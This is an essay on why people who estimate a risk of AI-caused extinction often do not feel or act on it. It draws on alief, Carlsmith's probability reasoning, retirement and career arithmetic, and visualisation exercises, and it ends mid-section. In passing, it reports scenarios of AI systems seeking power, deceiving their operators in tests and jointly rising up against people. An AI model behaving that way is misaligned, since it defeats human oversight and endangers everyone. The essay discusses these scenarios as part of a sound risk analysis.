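# Ways to close the gap between believing an AI risk estimate and feeling and acting on it

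## Knowing about a risk and feeling it

Some people who follow the debate about artificial intelligence conclude that it could cause human extinction and estimate how likely that is. Often this barely changes how they feel or spend their days. Psychologists, philosophers and people who work on AI risk have proposed explanations for this mismatch and ways to make the belief feel real. The main method is to imagine the consequences vividly and personally. This may do harm, since strong fear can impair thinking and wear people out.

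An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A *risk estimate* is the probability a person gives for a catastrophe, such as a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction (called "p(doom)" in forum slang). The estimate is one of the person's *explicit beliefs*, which are the things they say are true after reasoning about them. Their *gut feeling* is their automatic, emotional expectation, and it can differ from the estimate. For example, someone can say 10% while their body reacts as if nothing will happen. *Burnout* is the exhaustion, detachment from work and reduced effectiveness that follow long, unrelieved work stress, and it is a clear concern for anyone who tries to frighten themselves into working harder.

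Someone posting a question on an internet forum consciously and fully accepted that any of several existential risks could drive humanity extinct, but did not feel it. The writer compared this to implicit bias, the prejudice that people act on without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) gives the example of Frank, who explicitly believes that women and men are equally suited to careers outside the home but may still behave in biased ways.

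A commenter asked why anyone would want a belief in extinction to sink in, and suggested it might be better to be happy underneath and make decisions with the risks in mind. The writer replied that without enough terror they would do less to prevent extinction. Much of the advice about "feeling" AI risk depends on the same claim, that more terror leads to more effort, which could be false.

### Alief

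In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2008) coined the word "alief" for an automatic response that can run against a belief. Her main example is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway that opened in 2007 and extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who walk out on it believe that it will hold, since nobody who doubted it at all would step onto it. Yet a newspaper reporter watched one woman grip the glass side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other, unable to move toward the middle. She believed the floor was safe, but Gendler describes her alief as roughly "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

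Gendler defines an alief as a mental state that combines a representation, an emotion and a readiness to move. On the Skywalk, these are the appearance of a cliff, fear, and muscles preparing to retreat. Past association links the three, so one brings up the others. Something in the surroundings, or just a thought, can trigger an alief without the person noticing. A companion paper, *Alief in Action (and Reaction)* (Gendler, 2008), defines alief more loosely as an inborn or habitual tendency to respond in a set way to what seems to be there.

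An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin, which Gendler describes, shows how little such responses depend on what a person believes. Subjects watched an experimenter pour ordinary sugar into two bottles, then put a label of their choice on each. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a skull and crossbones also preceded by the word "not". Subjects were markedly reluctant to drink from the cup that the experimenter had sweetened from the bottle with the skull. The word and the picture were enough to cause this reluctance, even though subjects believed there was no cyanide in the cup and the label was a prompt to imagine that there was none.

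If automatic responses work that way, a risk estimate is unlikely to produce one. The statement "There is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction" comes with no image or remembered experience, and repeating it with more conviction doesn't add either.

The Skywalk is an awkward model for AI in one respect, because it runs the wrong way round. The visitor feels fear without believing in the danger, whereas the forum writer believes in the danger without feeling fear. Another of Gendler's examples fits better. She once flew to a meeting without her wallet and had to borrow cash from a friend. While telling him that she needed the money because she had no wallet, she was rooting through her bag for the wallet to put it in. She had not forgotten; she was saying it aloud at the time. An old routine simply kept running. Someone who talks about extinction over dinner and then goes back to comparing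 forty-year mortgages may be in much the same state. (Or may not: a mortgage is a reasonable thing to have in the other 90% of cases, so the mortgage alone proves nothing.)

Gendler distinguishes alief from doubt. She imagines that her child is in danger on the far side of a chasm and that the only way across is a glass bridge. She would cross, completely certain that the bridge was sound, and she would still shudder. With AI, doubt is harder to rule out, because someone who estimates a 10% chance of extinction expects that it won't happen, and mild unease might be about right. A fairer test is to compare their reaction with how they would feel if a surgeon told them that one patient in ten dies during the operation they need. If they would be distressed for weeks about the operation but are unmoved by the same risk of extinction, uncertainty alone does not explain the difference. The test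 works only if they trust both estimates equally, and people often don't.

The mismatch is not hypocrisy either, because a hypocrite professes a view that they do not hold. In *Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, the philosopher Keith Frankish describes Jo, who affirms that black people are no less trustworthy than white people but consistently behaves as if they were less trustworthy. Frankish calls this "apparent hypocrisy", and the word "apparent" matters because Jo is sincere. As far as anyone can tell, the forum writer is sincere too.

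Weakness of will differs from alief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will*, philosophers mostly use the phrase for individual actions that go against the agent's better judgment. A visitor who walks trembling to the middle of the Skywalk has the alief but no weakness of will, because she does what she judged best. A man who decides that he ought to write to his member of parliament about AI but watches television instead is weak-willed, whatever he feels.

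Some philosophers do not accept that alief is a separate kind of mental state. Kwong (2012), in *Resisting Aliefs*, argues that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, distinguishes what a person judges at a given moment from what they believe as a standing disposition. On his view, someone who sincerely says one thing but regularly acts on another is in an "in-between" state of belief. By that account, a person who says AI risk is 10% but lives as if it were zero does not quite believe the 10%. Gendler replies that people on the Skywalk show none of the usual signs of half-belief, since they would bet that the glass would hold and they draw all the right conclusions from its being safe.

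Another problem is that Gendler relied partly on experiments in which people walked more slowly to the elevator after doing a word puzzle seeded with terms about old age, a result other laboratories have since failed to reproduce. The examples of the cyanide label and the glass floor do not depend on it. Here the word "alief" can simply name the response, whether or not it is a basic ingredient of the mind.

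Gendler's idea is useful here because she also explains how aliefs can change. She argues that nobody can alieve at will, because the associations come from a person's own experience and that of their ancestors. But people can influence their aliefs indirectly, even when they know what they are doing. Setting a watch five minutes fast makes its owner hurry, even though they know it is fast. Repetition works too, so someone who crosses the glass often enough may stop hesitating.

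A third route is to consider a vivid particular case, which Gendler illustrates with a story from David Hume. Themistocles told the Athenians that he had a plan that would greatly benefit the city but had to stay secret. The plan was to burn the fleets of the other Greek states as they lay in a nearby harbour. Aristides, whom the Athenians trusted to hear it in private, reported that nothing could be more advantageous or more unjust, and the assembly rejected it unanimously. This did not surprise Hume, because the Athenians knew the benefit only "under the general notion of advantage". He thought the details would have tempted them far more. "Existential catastrophe" is a similarly general notion, and the advice to imagine it in personal detail in effect turns Hume's point into an exercise. Evidence that the exercise works would have to come from experiments on imagery and emotion, not from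 this story.

### Two gaps

People who discuss this problem tend not to distinguish the gap between a person's risk estimate and their feelings (the feeling gap) from the gap between their feelings and their actions (the action gap).

The feeling gap is the difference between believing a risk estimate and feeling afraid of the risk. For example, a software engineer may have read the arguments, put the chance of extinction from AI within her lifetime at 10%, and be able to defend that figure against objections. Yet she states it as calmly as she would a country's population, and she feels no fear then or later.

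Another reader of the same arguments, a father, lies awake over them and works out how old his daughter will be in 2040. But he does nothing about AI. He is not a researcher or a lobbyist, he cannot think of anything that would help, and after some weeks he stops reading the news. He has no feeling gap, and if anything he feels more than he can use, but his action gap is as wide as it could be.

Some people act on a risk estimate without feeling it. Most people who buy fire insurance, for example, are not afraid of fire when they buy it. A civil servant might read a report, find the reasoning sound, and calmly move to a team that works on AI safety. One person who answered the forum question works on AI risk full time, puts the chance of doom at roughly 50%, and is glad not to feel it fully.

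The forum writer's reasoning holds only if people fail to act on the estimate because they don't feel it. That may be true of the engineer, but it is plainly wrong about the father, whose nights would probably get worse if he imagined the risk more vividly, without getting him to write a letter. The civil servant doesn't need the feeling in order to act. So evidence that an exercise makes people more afraid of AI is evidence only about the feeling gap, and researchers have to measure separately whether those people then act.

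### Why the feeling might be missing

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* collects many of the proposed explanations for why people can believe an AI risk estimate without feeling it. PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, and the page is a guide to persuading people that ends with an invitation to join. It assumes that the danger is real and that people's calm is what needs explaining. Its explanations are hypotheses until someone tests them.

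The simplest explanation is that human extinction has no precedent. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can remember an example of human extinction. PauseAI adds that humans have innate fears of heights, sudden noises and large animals with sharp teeth, and that a superintelligent AI triggers none of them. This fits Gendler's account. The Skywalk frightens people who know it is safe because it looks like a cliff, while most people who think AI is dangerous encounter it as a text box, which doesn't look frightening.

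A related explanation is that people have no clear picture of the event. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped lead to present-day AI, said of the threat from systems smarter than humans, "We have no idea what it's going to look like" (interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post). He was talking about how uncertain the risk is, but his remark also suggests why it is hard to imagine. People can easily picture a flood or a nuclear explosion, but to picture an AI catastrophe they have to choose one scenario among many. Each scenario is unlikely on its own, so it is easy to dismiss the one they chose and the risk along with it.

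Another explanation is *scope insensitivity*, the tendency for concern to grow far more slowly than the size of the harm. PauseAI points out that a 1% chance of 8 billion deaths equals, in expectation, the certain death of 80 million people; at 10% the figure is 800 million. Hardly anyone feels the difference between those two figures. Researchers have found this tendency many times when asking people what a public good is worth to them, so this explanation has more evidence behind it than most. It explains why extinction does not feel eighty times worse than a disaster one-eightieth the size, but it less easily explains why someone would feel nothing, since news of a single death can be upsetting.

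PauseAI also blames the normality of everyday life. People judge what deserves alarm by those around them, and most of what they hear from friends, colleagues and online feeds is about other things. The group cites the attacks of September 11, 2001, when survivors waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers and about a thousand people stopped to shut down their computers or finish other office tasks. The example does not quite fit, because those people were slow to conclude that the buildings would fall, while the engineer formed her 10% estimate long ago. Several of PauseAI's other explanations, such as the pull of conspiracy theories and the difficulty of the technical arguments, also concern people who do not accept the risk.

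The last common explanation is that people avoid thinking about death, especially their own, and keep their belief about AI risk separate from the rest of their lives. This is plausible but the hardest explanation to test, because both calm and suppressed distress count as signs of avoidance. PauseAI also lists avoidance as an obstacle to action, along with the sense of powerlessness that keeps the sleepless father from acting.

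Many people have predicted the end of the world and all of them have been wrong, which PauseAI lists among the reasons why AI risk is hard to believe. A sceptic would count it as evidence against the risk. Someone who feels calm about a 10% estimate may have run into a psychological barrier, or may be giving weight to something the argument left out, and PauseAI's list offers no way to tell which. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith favours bringing gut feelings into line with explicit beliefs, but only to the extent that the explicit beliefs are more accurate.

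## Should the feeling match the estimate?

For years Carlsmith suspected that his lack of fear about AI might be more accurate than the argument for worrying. In a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he explains why he came to trust his calm less, and uses simple probability to calculate how worried a person should be before the danger is in front of them.

### Why calm is weak evidence

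Carlsmith first heard about AI risk in 2013 from someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. He laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. Later he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how machines much smarter than people could escape human control, and found the argument strong enough to take seriously, but the risk still didn't feel real. When he thought about nuclear war he pictured charred cities, and when he thought about engineered diseases he pictured body bags. For AI he had "nano-bots", which he wasn't good at imagining. After taking a job at the institute, he asked someone there how to imagine an AI killing everyone, and they suggested "whirling knives".

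At the time, he took his lack of fear as a sign that the argument might be wrong. Gut feelings sometimes reflect things that explicit reasoning misses, so perhaps he should be less confident in it. He changed his mind partly because he noticed how calm people can be about things that really are coming.

Carlsmith uses war as one example. He quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who compares calling AI risk abstract to calling the Second World War abstract in 1935 because it hadn't happened yet. He adds the example of young men who enlist when a war begins. If asked beforehand, they might well have said that the trenches would be unpleasant and that some of their friends would die. They were right, but they set out among flags and smiling relatives and didn't feel it until they got there. His other example is a person's own death. Everyone knows that they will die, and feeling calm about it is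 no reason to doubt it. Yet when a doctor shows them a scan and says they have months to live, they react as though they had learned something new.

A feeling is evidence about a danger only if the person would feel differently if the danger were absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a danger a 10% chance and feels calm. If they would feel calm in 90% of the cases where the danger is real and in 95% of the cases where it isn't, their calm should lower the estimate only to about 9.5%. Now suppose an experienced nurse gives a patient a 10% chance of collapsing and feels calm. If she would feel calm about only 20% of the patients who are about to collapse and about 95% of those who aren't, her calm should lower the estimate to just over 2%. She has had the chance to learn from watching many patients collapse, but nobody has had that kind of practice with superintelligent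 AI.

Carlsmith also gives two examples from AI. He had expected language models to improve fast, but he still felt alarmed when he tried the newest ones. In 2022 a friend remarked that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and Carlsmith agreed without giving it more thought. Months later researchers published a paper in which 25 AI characters lived in a small computer-game town and organised a Valentine's Day party, and it suddenly felt more likely to him that he was in a simulation himself. Both times, something he had already predicted surprised him, so his feelings had lagged behind what he knew. These are one man's recollections, and he also describes people who watch a machine do something they once expected to find terrifying, notice that they still have the same flat and the same back pain, and feel little.

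### Worry that a person can predict

If calm is a poor guide to how worried to be, people need another standard. Carlsmith proposes that they should be about as worried now as they expect to be, on average, when they meet the systems in question. This comes from a basic rule of probability, that an estimate today should equal the average of the estimates a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. People can follow this rule and still know which way their estimate will probably move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to check the newspaper, has a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero, which average to 99%.

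His main example uses GPT-6, which in 2023 was a hypothetical future model. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to GPT-6 being "scary smart". They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is, and at 10% if it isn't. Their overall estimate should be:

0.80 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.42

Someone with a 42% risk estimate might think there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be frightening and raise their estimate to 50%, and a 20% chance that it won't be and their estimate will fall to 10%. Their estimate will probably rise, but the average change is zero, because an 80% chance of an 8-point rise offsets a 20% chance of a 32-point fall.

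Now suppose that the same person makes the estimate from a distance, and the thought of a frightening GPT-6 doesn't frighten them. They guess that the chance of catastrophe in that case would be 20% instead of 50%:

0.80 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.18

So they say 18%. But if they then meet the model and feel that the chance is 50%, their estimate has nearly tripled because of an event they had thought 80% likely.

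To show the problem with this, Carlsmith imagines a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe happens, ignoring the fact that nobody would be alive to collect. A buyer offers the person $30 for the ticket, but only if GPT-6 turns out to be frightening. The person thinks the chance of catastrophe would then be 20%, so they value the ticket at $20 and agree, expecting to gain $10. When GPT-6 arrives, their estimate rises to 50%, and they have to sell a ticket they now value at $50 for $30. If they bought one back for $50, they would be $20 down whether or not the catastrophe happened. They may also regret other things they did because of the 18% estimate, such as how little they worked on making AI safe.

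Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which splits one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan and understand the world becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
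| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. But he had given only a 65% chance that the systems would arrive at all, so he was implying a risk of about 8% (5% divided by 65%) if they did. He would have to look at machines that beat the best humans at science, strategy and persuasion and feel about 92% sure that things would be all right. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more scared than that. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10%, and he still described it as "double-digit" in November 2025, when he moved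 from the funder Open Philanthropy to the AI company Anthropic.

The same averaging limits how often an estimate can jump. Suppose someone's estimate is 5%, and they think there is a 60% chance that it will later be 10% or higher. Even if it falls to zero in every other case, their average future estimate is at least 0.6 × 10%, or 6%, so their current estimate should already be above 5%. In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their estimate will rise x-fold, which limits the chance of doubling to 50%.

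This is a tight limit for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate can give at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever reach 0.2%, and at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that it will ever reach 1%. If they also think that AI will probably become very impressive, and suspect that they would feel at least 1% worried when it did, their estimates are inconsistent. (Thorstad now calls his figure too generous, and he doubts that estimating AI risk makes sense at all, which is a different objection.) The rule also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone at 99.99% can give at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever drop to 99%.

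A predictable rise in worry isn't always a mistake. In an example that Carlsmith takes from Grace, a passenger in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passenger will probably see no sign, which would confirm the waterfall and raise the risk to 10%. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but catastrophe unlikely should expect to get more worried in a similar way. But the passenger's estimate rises by only two percentage points. If it jumps to 50%, they have either learned something else or misjudged the risk earlier.

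Carlsmith doesn't want people to apply any of this too mechanically. He imagines someone who is pressed for the chance that the next president will be a potato, says one in 10^50, and then changes it to one in 10^40. Under the 1/x rule such a jump should almost never happen, but it only shows that the person never had a precise estimate. Carlsmith's own estimate more than doubled soon after the 2021 report. Under the rule, he should have thought an increase that large less than 50% likely. He may have seen enough new evidence to justify it, or he may have been wrong before, in which case he thinks it better to say "oops" than to hold the new figure down for consistency.

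### When the gut may be right

The arithmetic shows only that a person who expects to estimate 50% later, and trusts that reaction, can't consistently say 18% now. If they think the reaction will be a mistake, they can keep the 18% and plan to ignore their panic, a possibility Carlsmith raises himself. For example, a person with a flying phobia knows they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but that gives them no reason to raise their estimate the day before.

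He calls it a judgment call, and about the future he mostly sides with his later self, who will have seen more. He insists that this apply in both directions, so if he meets advanced AI and feels less afraid than he does now, that should count too. He also trusts direct experience where someone can know a fact without having taken it in. He writes that a soldier on the ground knows what a casualty means, even though a journalist may have the accurate count.

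The comparison is a good one, but it gives less support to the 50% than he needs. In it the journalist has the number. What the soldier knows better is how bad each death is, and being close to some of them could easily lead him to misjudge how many there are. In the same way, someone who meets a frightening AI may understand better what it would be like to lose control of it without learning much about how likely that is. They may of course learn something about the likelihood too, for example if the system deceives its operators in a test. That should raise the estimate of anyone who reads the test results, frightened or not. A jump that comes from closeness alone looks more like the flying phobia, and laboratory studies have found that strong emotion makes people less sensitive to probabilities. (Carlsmith adds that making AI doom vivid isn't always good for the person doing it, whatever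 it does for their accuracy.)

A gut feeling can also pick up a bad argument. People often sense that an investment pitch is wrong before they can say why, and those who don't act on that sense until they can refute the pitch lose money. Carlsmith thinks that anyone who professes a belief without feeling it should stop and wonder, and he warns that people who tell others to ignore their gut are sometimes trying to get past their defences. The case for AI catastrophe gives some grounds for suspicion, because it has several steps, uses loose concepts and concerns events that nobody has seen. On some days Carlsmith can't see how things could go well, but on others the story that all the important AIs will have long-term goals, deceive people together and then rise up at once strikes him as "pretty specific".

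In that second mood, he has an objection he can examine, which is whether the argument really needs all those details. The best use for a doubtful feeling about AI risk seems to be as a reason to go back through the argument and look for whatever set it off. If the person finds a weak step, they should lower the estimate. If they look properly and find nothing, and they would probably have felt calm either way, the feeling shouldn't count for much.

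Checking the steps of an argument doesn't help with the arguments a person never hears. People who find AI alarming write books and long reports about it, while many who aren't alarmed work on something else and write nothing about it. In a sceptical 2023 forum post, the forecaster Nuño Sempere gave this sort of selection as one reason he was uneasy about very high risk estimates. Another was the uncertainty that builds up over long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts.

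Friends who agree with each other can make the problem worse. In *AI Practical Advice for the Worried*, Mowshowitz (2023) recalls people around him who once took drastic positions about the near future that, in his view, made little physical sense. He blames a "local social information cascade", in which people treat each other's agreement as independent evidence when it all comes from the same few sources, and he asks readers to consider whether it is happening again. Carlsmith worried that joining Anthropic might put him in an echo chamber, so he planned to keep talking to people with other views.

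Feeling calm about AI risk is a bad correction for one-sided reading. It might lower an inflated estimate, but it would lower an accurate one just as much, because the calm doesn't depend on which arguments the person has missed. They would do better to read the strongest sceptics and revise the estimate in light of their arguments.

### Acting on a 10% risk

Acting on an estimate of AI risk means comparing how each option would turn out with and without the catastrophe. People who complain that nobody acts as if AI risk were real often picture someone who is certain of catastrophe, but if the risk is 10%, a person who acts that way has a 90% chance of being wrong. How much the estimate should change a decision depends on how much the catastrophe would alter the value of each option, and on whether the decision makes the catastrophe less likely. Mowshowitz applies this reasoning to nuclear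 war, where he thinks a small but real risk shouldn't radically change what people do unless their actions affect the risk.

In this invented example, a woman of 45 earns $60,000 a year, saves 15% of it ($9,000) and plans to retire at 65. She thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction within those 20 years.

*Her retirement saving.* If humanity goes extinct, her savings are worth nothing. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, Denkenberger (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, multiplying the usual amount by the chance that transformative AI, meaning AI that remakes society for better or worse, will not arrive before retirement. If she applies the rule to extinction alone, she saves 90% of her usual $9,000, or $8,100.

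A textbook model gives nearly the same answer. Suppose that the benefit she gets from spending grows with its logarithm, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, and that she will have no other income after 65. Her best saving rate is then w / (1 + w), where w is the weight she gives to her retirement relative to her working years. A rate of 15% means that w is about 0.176. With a 10% chance that she never gets to retire, w falls to 0.159 and the best rate to 13.7%, or about $8,220 a year. On either calculation she spends an extra $800 or $900 a year, which her friends would hardly notice. If she stopped saving altogether, there would be a 90% chance that humanity was still here when she turned 65 and she had no savings from those 20 years.

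Denkenberger's own version can lead to much bigger cuts in saving, because it counts every kind of transformative AI, including the kind that makes everyone rich. If she gave all of these outcomes a 50% chance in total, she would halve her saving from $9,000 to $4,500. On her figures, most of that cut would come from hoping for abundance and only a fifth from fearing extinction. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Elon Musk tells people not to bother saving for retirement because AI and robots will end scarcity. Mowshowitz would have her save most of what she normally would, since money could be useful in many strange futures as well as in normal ones. In the United States, she could also empty a retirement account early for a 10% penalty plus tax.

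Some people who work on AI risk save very little. In *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, a first-person account of coming to worry about AI, a researcher says that nobody at his workplace takes more than the minimum pension because they all doubt they will need it. That could make sense for people who are almost sure that AI will either kill them or make them rich, but it wouldn't follow from the writer's own estimate of "maybe like 20%". The writer settled on that number when a friend asked for one, as a compromise between feeling that things are usually fine and feeling that this would definitely be terrible, so it is a poor basis for deciding how much to save.

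Even people with much higher estimates have reason to keep much of their ordinary life unchanged. Mowshowitz considers someone who thinks human-level AI is nearly inevitable by 2050 and will almost certainly kill everyone. He concludes that even this person shouldn't borrow much unless they have a great use for the money, because the loan could easily come due while everyone is still alive.

The same 10% could matter far more for her choice of career, because her work might change the risk. Suppose 10,000 people who spent their careers on AI safety could together lower the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. By PauseAI's arithmetic, that one percentage point equals 80 million lives, or 8,000 per person. If that guess is a hundred times too optimistic, each of them still saves 80 lives, which is more than most people save in most jobs. On these figures, she should look seriously at changing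 careers, even if it meant a large pay cut. She doesn't need to be sure of the danger. Mowshowitz notes that it takes "vastly less certainty" to work on the problem than to stake one's finances on it.

This calculation is much shakier than the one about her pension. It rests on a guess about what 10,000 people could achieve, and multiplying by the world's population makes almost any guess look impressive. The work could also do harm. According to Mowshowitz, people who go into AI to help usually end up making the situation worse by making the systems more capable. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, but he is less sure than he would like to be, and he believes the company has a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction. Another person with the same risk estimate could reasonably refuse to work there and campaign to stop the company.

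Self-interest would not justify the change of career. Her share of the reduction in her own risk of dying is one percentage point divided by 10,000, or one in a million, and few people would take a large pay cut for that. The reason to switch is to reduce the risk to everyone else. If she tried to make the risk feel real by imagining her own death, and became afraid only for herself, the fear could easily push her towards the wrong decision, such as emptying her pension and staying in her job.

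Some apparent failures to act on an estimate are correct behaviour. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction can pay into a pension and have children without contradicting themselves. It would be odder if they had relevant skills but had never spent a weekend finding out whether they could help, because that is the decision their estimate could affect most.

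## Exercises people use and what they report

Someone may recheck the argument, still put the risk at about 10%, still feel nothing, and decide to work on the feeling itself. Most exercises for doing this come from internet forums and reasoning workshops. Almost all the evidence that they work comes from people's own accounts of trying them.

### Picturing the deaths of friends

One forum writer had spent a lot of time telling people that AI could be very dangerous. Some listeners froze. Others called it an interesting thought experiment, or joked that they hadn't cared much about the world anyway. The writer thinks an ordinary person freezes once they have fully absorbed the argument, and suggests visualisation as a way to absorb it.

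One exercise uses a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. In the scenario, everybody already carries a dormant virus, and a chemical trigger activates it. The person closes their eyes and pictures themselves at home in their usual spot, filling in details such as the lamps, the sun coming through the windows and the softness of the sofa. They imagine hosting a drinks party and greeting each of their best friends by name as they arrive. Then the trigger goes off, and they watch their friends collapse one at a time and hear each one's last words, adding any detail that makes the scene more believable.

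On Gendler's account, this could work because the party gives people something to picture, which a bare risk estimate does not, and because the guests are real friends, about whom people already have feelings.

The exercise is painful, and the writer's mind "writhes and struggles" to get away from the scene. The writer takes this as a sign that it is working, and says it makes them more motivated and more committed to the cause. But they tell readers to skip it if they aren't ready, and admit that they only do it half-heartedly themselves.

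The writer's account shows that the exercise can upset someone who already believes in the danger. It doesn't show how often that happens, because people who tried it and felt nothing are unlikely to write a post about it. It also doesn't show that the writer did anything differently afterwards. People can feel more motivated without working more, so a diary of hours worked, over some weeks with the exercise and some without, would be much better evidence.

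An online guidance document on how to feel about AI risk contains similar advice. It says readers who want the risk to feel more real should "zoom in" by imagining their own family and friends dying rather than thinking abstractly about humanity being killed. The aim is a moderate amount of feeling. According to the document, people who feel nothing tend to pay lip service to the problem, while people who panic act in a rush, and some have been so overwhelmed that they proposed dangerous schemes that wouldn't have helped. It advises readers to consider their work and mental health first, and to talk to someone who may judge their likely reaction more objectively. This is sensible, but it gives readers no way to know in advance how much feeling will be too much.

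One AI safety researcher worried that they were too calm, and that this might mean they were lying to themselves about believing in the risk. To test this, they visualised the catastrophe, or something that symbolised it, and waited to see whether an emotion came up or something seemed false. They felt a "calm meditative sadness", and concluded that panic suits dangers that are minutes away, unlike AI. Someone else in the discussion suggested that people stay calm more easily when they think they have the beginnings of a solution, and this researcher had a theory of their own to work on.

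Some people imagine disasters to become calmer. The *Participant Handbook* (Sabien, 2021) of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, describes "negative visualization" as a Stoic technique in which people imagine bad things happening to the people and projects they care about. This is almost exactly what happens at the drinks party, but the purpose of negative visualization is to cope better with such losses and appreciate the present more. Repetition might also dull the fear, as it can on the Skywalk, so a person who imagined their friends' deaths every morning to stay frightened of AI might find after a month that the scene no longer bothered them.

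The exercise also leaves out the probability. Everyone at the party dies, so someone who puts the risk at 1% imagines the same scene as someone who puts it at 90%. Whatever dread they feel, both still have to weigh the odds separately when deciding about a pension or a job.

### Putting the AI in the picture

The guests at the drinks party die of a virus, and no AI appears, so the scene would look the same if a terrorist had released the virus. A person could come away dreading the loss of their friends but feel no differently about the next language model.

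Another forum writer had the same problem. After watching many hours of experts discussing extinction, they thought that people who feared losing their jobs to AI showed more fitting emotion than the experts did. The writer wanted someone to describe superintelligence in a way that frightened them as much as a lion's den would. They asked readers to imagine watching lions at a zoo, then standing inside the enclosure, then seeing a lion sprint towards them. The fear is supposed to grow at each step, even though the reader is only reading. The writer compared the usual arguments about AI to an odorless gas, which people don't notice leaking unless someone has added a scent.

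One commenter suggested imagining a disaster film that stops before the hopeful ending, leaving an empty planet with no surviving record of humanity. The commenter said it should feel like burning the family photographs. The writer could picture this easily, but it had little effect on them because the scene didn't show how a superintelligence had caused it.

Another commenter proposed an exercise about speed. The person imagines that people on Earth control a robot on an alien world and choose one movement a month. Each month lasts a thirtieth of a second for the aliens, so the humans get two and a half years to plan for every second the aliens have to react, and can easily outmaneuver them. Then the person swaps the roles, so that an AI operates the robot and humans are the slow ones. This at least makes the AI's advantage part of the scene. But the writer had already watched an animated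 film of the story behind the suggestion. It had made superintelligence easier to grasp, but they had since forgotten about it.

That makes it hard to say how often anyone should do these exercises. If the effect fades within weeks, people need to repeat them, but repetition may also make the images stop working.

The guidance document's other technique is for readers to write their own detailed story of how a catastrophe might happen, like the one the film *The Day After* gave Ronald Reagan about nuclear war. They have to decide which AI system causes it, who runs the system, what it does first and why nobody stops it. Writing the story could make the danger more vivid. It could also expose a step they can't make believable, which would be a reason to revisit their estimate. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as written, even if it makes the story more convincing.

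Fortune quotes Hinton giving a 10% to 20% chance that AI systems will take over, which he called "just a wild guess". He said the best way to understand the danger emotionally is to think of us as someone raising a tiger cub, which is cute now but could kill them when it grows up. The image draws on people's existing fear of large predators, and it explains why a harmless-looking chatbot might still be worrying. But it assumes the hardest part of the argument, that AI will grow into something as dangerous as an adult tiger, when nobody has yet seen what a fully developed AI can do.

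### Imagining success instead

The forum respondent who works full time on AI risk has also spent a long time on the neuroscience of motivation. They advise anyone who wants to feel a belief to think often and in detail about its consequences, making them personal and as vivid as possible. They are "pretty sure" that the images must be strong enough to produce an emotion, which repetition then ties to the abstract idea.

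But they don't recommend it for extinction, and they don't do it themselves. They think more terror would probably make them work a little harder for a while, after which they might well burn out. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* gives some support to this concern. It is a first-person account by someone who did come to feel their beliefs about AI on a gut level, with costs as well as benefits.

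Their alternative is to use the same method on a good outcome, picturing as often and in as much detail as possible what life could be like if people succeed in making superintelligent AI safe. The answerer likes to imagine huge numbers of people and sentient AIs having adventures in near-perfect simulations, where they can't get in each other's way. Readers who find that too strange can pick something more ordinary. The answerer isn't sure this works as well as fear, but expects it to be a lot more fun.

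In his handbook, Sabien similarly advises readers to let their wants "come alive". He describes a vegan who goes out with friends, finds yet again that they can eat only lettuce, and learns to stop looking forward to dinner. This protects them from disappointment but leaves them rather hollow. Someone who expects AI to go badly could lose interest in the future in the same way, and picturing a good future might restore some of that interest. Sabien accepts that disappointment hurts more when a person has let themselves hope.

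Imagining success doesn't make the danger feel real, though it might still get the engineer from the earlier example to act on her 10% estimate. But if she spends every evening picturing the benefits of superintelligence, she may start wanting it to arrive sooner and take a job making AI more powerful. To avoid that, she could also picture people doing the work to solve the safety problem first.

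Some people stay motivated by not picturing the future. In The Singju Post's transcript of his interview with Hinton, Bartlett describes a clip in which Elon Musk goes silent for about 12 seconds when asked about careers in a world of advanced AI, then says he needs a "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated. Musk was talking about whether human work will still matter, not about extinction, but he too deliberately avoids feeling what he believes because feeling it would make it harder to work.

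### Arguing it out with oneself

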